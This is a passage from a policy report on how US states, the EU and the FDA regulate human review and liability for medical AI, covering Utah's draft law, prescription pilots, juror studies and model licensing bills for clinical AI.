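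Colorado therefore accepts live supervision for conversation but requires prior review for plans. This is reasonable because a therapist in the conversation can correct a clumsy sentence within seconds, while a client may follow a bad plan for weeks. An AI that talked a client through a panic attack with the therapist present would be lawful in Colorado but not in Illinois.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

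The EU's AI Act requires oversight of the system more than review of each answer. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, hospitals that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*).

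Neither article requires a clinician to approve each message before a patient reads it. A hospital could probably comply by giving a trained nurse the job of monitoring the assistant and the power to switch it off, which Utah wouldn't count as meaningful review. But unlike Utah's definition, the EU rules make the developer responsible for building software that people can supervise.

It is unclear which patient-support tools these duties cover. Dennstädt and colleagues list patient triage algorithms as high-risk, but put symptom checkers on a hospital's website in the limited-risk category, where the main duty is to tell people that they are using AI. But a symptom checker that suggests how long a patient can wait for care is doing triage. A symptom checker may also count as a medical device, depending on its maker's intended purpose, and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety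 assessment is high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 but aren't yet in force. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act names, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, breaking them can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

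### Why US device law separates patients from clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover recommendations to patients.

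Software that shows a doctor "This is probably a tension headache", along with its reasons, could therefore be exempt, while sending the same sentence straight to the woman could make the software a medical device. The exemption depends on whether the software is designed to let a professional review its reasoning, so a tool could keep it even if every doctor in the clinic approved its suggestions without reading them.

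In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. For example, the agency now tolerates some software that gives clinicians a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Guidance can't extend the exemption to software for patients, because the statute limits it to software for clinicians.

Many patient-facing tools reach the public anyway. The FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against some low-risk software, including apps that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. Whether the rules apply also depends on a product's intended use, so companies have a reason to say that a chatbot isn't meant for diagnosis, as OpenAI does of ChatGPT's health mode.

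The FDA has also signalled no plan to intervene in Utah, the Associated Press reports. *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Zinsmaster, 2026) points out that state law governs the practice of medicine, but the FDA has separate responsibilities. Utah's agreements waive only state rules, so they wouldn't protect a company if the FDA later decided to intervene.

### Who is liable when the review fails?

Suppose a doctor approves the message about Thursday and the woman has a bleed. Under Utah's draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself breach the standard of care. Courts would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard, unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake.

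If the woman had written that the pain was "like being hit with a bat", and her words appeared above the draft, the doctor should have caught the error. If she had written only "bad headache", the outcome is less clear. Nothing on the screen was false, but a careful doctor might have noticed that nobody had asked how fast the pain came on. A jury would have to decide whether the absence of that question was enough to reveal the error.

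The presumption could also discourage useful warnings. In the traffic-light trial described earlier, physicians did better when they saw a rating beside each of ChatGPT's recommendations. But if a doctor overlooked a red light, that would be strong evidence against her, so doctors might prefer software that shows fewer warnings. The draft partly offsets this because the presumption wouldn't protect hospitals or developers, who could still be liable for how they chose, configured or monitored the system.

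#### The doctor who has no time to check

A doctor who has to approve 100 messages an hour takes the blame for replies sent under her name, but she has little control over the risk. The clinic sets the pace, and the developer's software determines what the drafts leave out.

In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, advised that physicians who choose to use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The American Medical Association's policy, adopted in 2019, focuses more on who could have prevented the harm. If an organisation makes doctors use an AI in a way that stops them from reducing the risk, the association wants that organisation to be liable. It also wants developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for their systems' failures and carry insurance.

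These positions are compatible when a doctor chooses the tool and has time to check it. They conflict when she has neither the choice nor the time, and the association's approach seems fairer in that case. It also gives the clinic a reason to reduce the caseload, which the doctor may have no power to do.

Utah's draft would partly do this. It would stop hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment, so the doctor could refuse the drafts and write her own replies. A review too hurried to be meaningful would also arguably mean that an assistive system counts as autonomous, and different liability rules would then apply. The draft treats whoever controls a directive or autonomous system as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to configure or disable the system. Nonalgorithmic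 points out that the text does not exclude hospitals.

A patient could recover the full amount from any one of these parties. If a jury awarded $1 million and the developer was a bankrupt start-up, a hospital that controlled the system might have to pay all of it. Hospitals would therefore have a strong reason to check a developer's finances and insurance before using its software.

#### What jurors think of doctors who disagree with an AI

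Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked 652 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when no AI was involved and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. It fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. Nonalgorithmic describes both studies.

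The participants judged written cases about scans, not real lawsuits about messages. The AI was right in these cases, so the studies don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who approved an AI's mistake. But a doctor who expects to be blamed for overriding a correct AI has a reason to approve drafts she doubts, which would make review less useful.

The second study suggests that doctors could protect themselves legally by recording their own view before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues found that doing so didn't raise physicians' scores, so the legal benefit may be larger than the medical one.

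#### Whose name is on the prescription?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* describes a rule the Office is still developing. The Office wants liability to fall "where the real decision was made, rather than on whoever is easiest to name". Its prescription pilots don't fully follow that principle. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol for the software. In the later phases, the physician could therefore have to answer for a renewal she hadn't seen before it went out.

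This arrangement does give an injured patient someone to hold responsible. The Office also forbids participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms. It requires them either to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to self-insure. The new draft would confirm that no such agreement can waive malpractice liability.

The state gives up some of its own enforcement. It agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. For Expect Fitness, it also set aside parts of its medical, pharmacy and physical therapy laws, Holland & Knight reports. Professional discipline can stop a dangerous practice before it injures another patient, rather than compensating a patient after an injury as a malpractice suit can. The state can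 still end an agreement at any time, which would have much the same effect as discipline if the state noticed the problem early enough.

#### When there is no clinician to sue

Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question at home may have no clinician to hold responsible. Malpractice claims generally depend on a professional relationship with the patient, and OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Injured users have to rely on other claims, for example that the product was defective or that the company misled them. The pending suits against OpenAI may show how far such claims can succeed.

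California has filled part of this gap. One law prohibits AI from presenting itself as a licensed health professional, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). AB 1979 treats companies that offer health care chatbots as health care providers, but only for medical privacy. A Californian who describes her headache to a chatbot marketed for health will therefore have legal protection for what she tells it, but the law doesn't give her a malpractice claim if the answer injures her.

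A chatbot that names a likely cause for a headache seems to fit the description, in Utah's draft law, of a system that diagnoses without meaningful review. If the final law covers general chatbots, OpenAI would need an agreement with Utah before ChatGPT could answer such questions there, and patients could sue the company as a provider. That would close the gap in liability, but OpenAI might respond by blocking health questions in Utah, including those from people with no doctor to ask. The legislature should therefore state whether the law covers these products.

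### Should states license the AI as a provider?

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, proposes another way to make somebody responsible. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would have states license the company that runs a clinical AI as a new type of health care provider. The company would need insurance equivalent to malpractice cover. It would also have to tell patients when an AI is treating them and preserve their right to human review. New licensees would spend two years in a supervised trial, during which the AI would have to match or exceed human safety benchmarks.

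The institute argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do, so the choice is between tools inside the health system and unregulated ones outside it. It also counts long waits and closed rural hospitals as harms that continue while regulators hesitate. The argument is serious, because a licensed, insured company that must report its errors would be easier to hold responsible than a consumer chatbot. The bill's definition of a reportable adverse event includes "inappropriate triage or failure to escalate care".

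But the bill would exempt some of the riskiest advice. Software that only makes suggestions and leaves the decision to the patient would need no licence for non-critical conditions. The bill classifies a condition by how the patient presents and what information is reasonably available at the time, not by the later diagnosis. If a woman with a bleed never mentions how fast the pain came on, her condition would probably look non-critical, and unlicensed software could tell her that Thursday seems soon enough. The exemption would be safer if it applied only when the software had first asked about the main warning signs.

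The liability terms are also more favourable to companies than those in Utah's draft. The bill would cap non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, for companies in the trial period, and give a legal safe harbour to those that substantially comply with its rules. Non-economic damages matter most to patients with little income to lose, such as retired people, so these patients would bear more of the losses from experiments meant to widen access.

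The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators, has posted a version of the text called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. A member submitted the draft, and it becomes official policy only if a task force and ALEC's board approve it. The Iowa Legislature has published a draft House bill that uses the same type of licence.

ALEC's version makes new restrictions hard to adopt. A rule that materially limits what the AI may do needs substantial evidence of a risk to patients and six votes on a nine-member advisory board. Four seats are for clinicians and four for experts in fields such as AI, ethics and patient safety, so either group could block a rule by voting together. Supporters want to stop doctors from using safety rules to protect their incomes. But justified restrictions would be just as hard to pass.

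Medical regulators worry more about approving AI too early. Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy group, supported the Utah Medical Licensing Board's call to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The State of Utah's presentation *AI in Clinical Medicine* acknowledges that there is no established standard for governing AI that works with limited physician supervision, and no standard way to report near misses. It also lists a licensing model among the ideas under discussion nationally. That model includes a defined scope, proof of competence and supervised use, so licensing an AI is compatible with human review.

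The main disagreement is about what to allow while there is little evidence. The Cicero Institute's bill presumes that an AI service is allowed unless somebody identifies a specific risk. The Office says that Utah's pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". Utah's approach is safer for rare, serious errors. Even 250 renewals without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of about 1.2%, so a regulator who had to identify a specific risk first might not find one until many more patients had used the service.

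Federal payment rules could affect human review as much as state licences do. On 29 October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Comments were due by 1 December, and the text is still a draft. If Medicare paid the same for an answer with or without a clinician's review, clinics would have a financial reason to drop the review wherever state law allowed.
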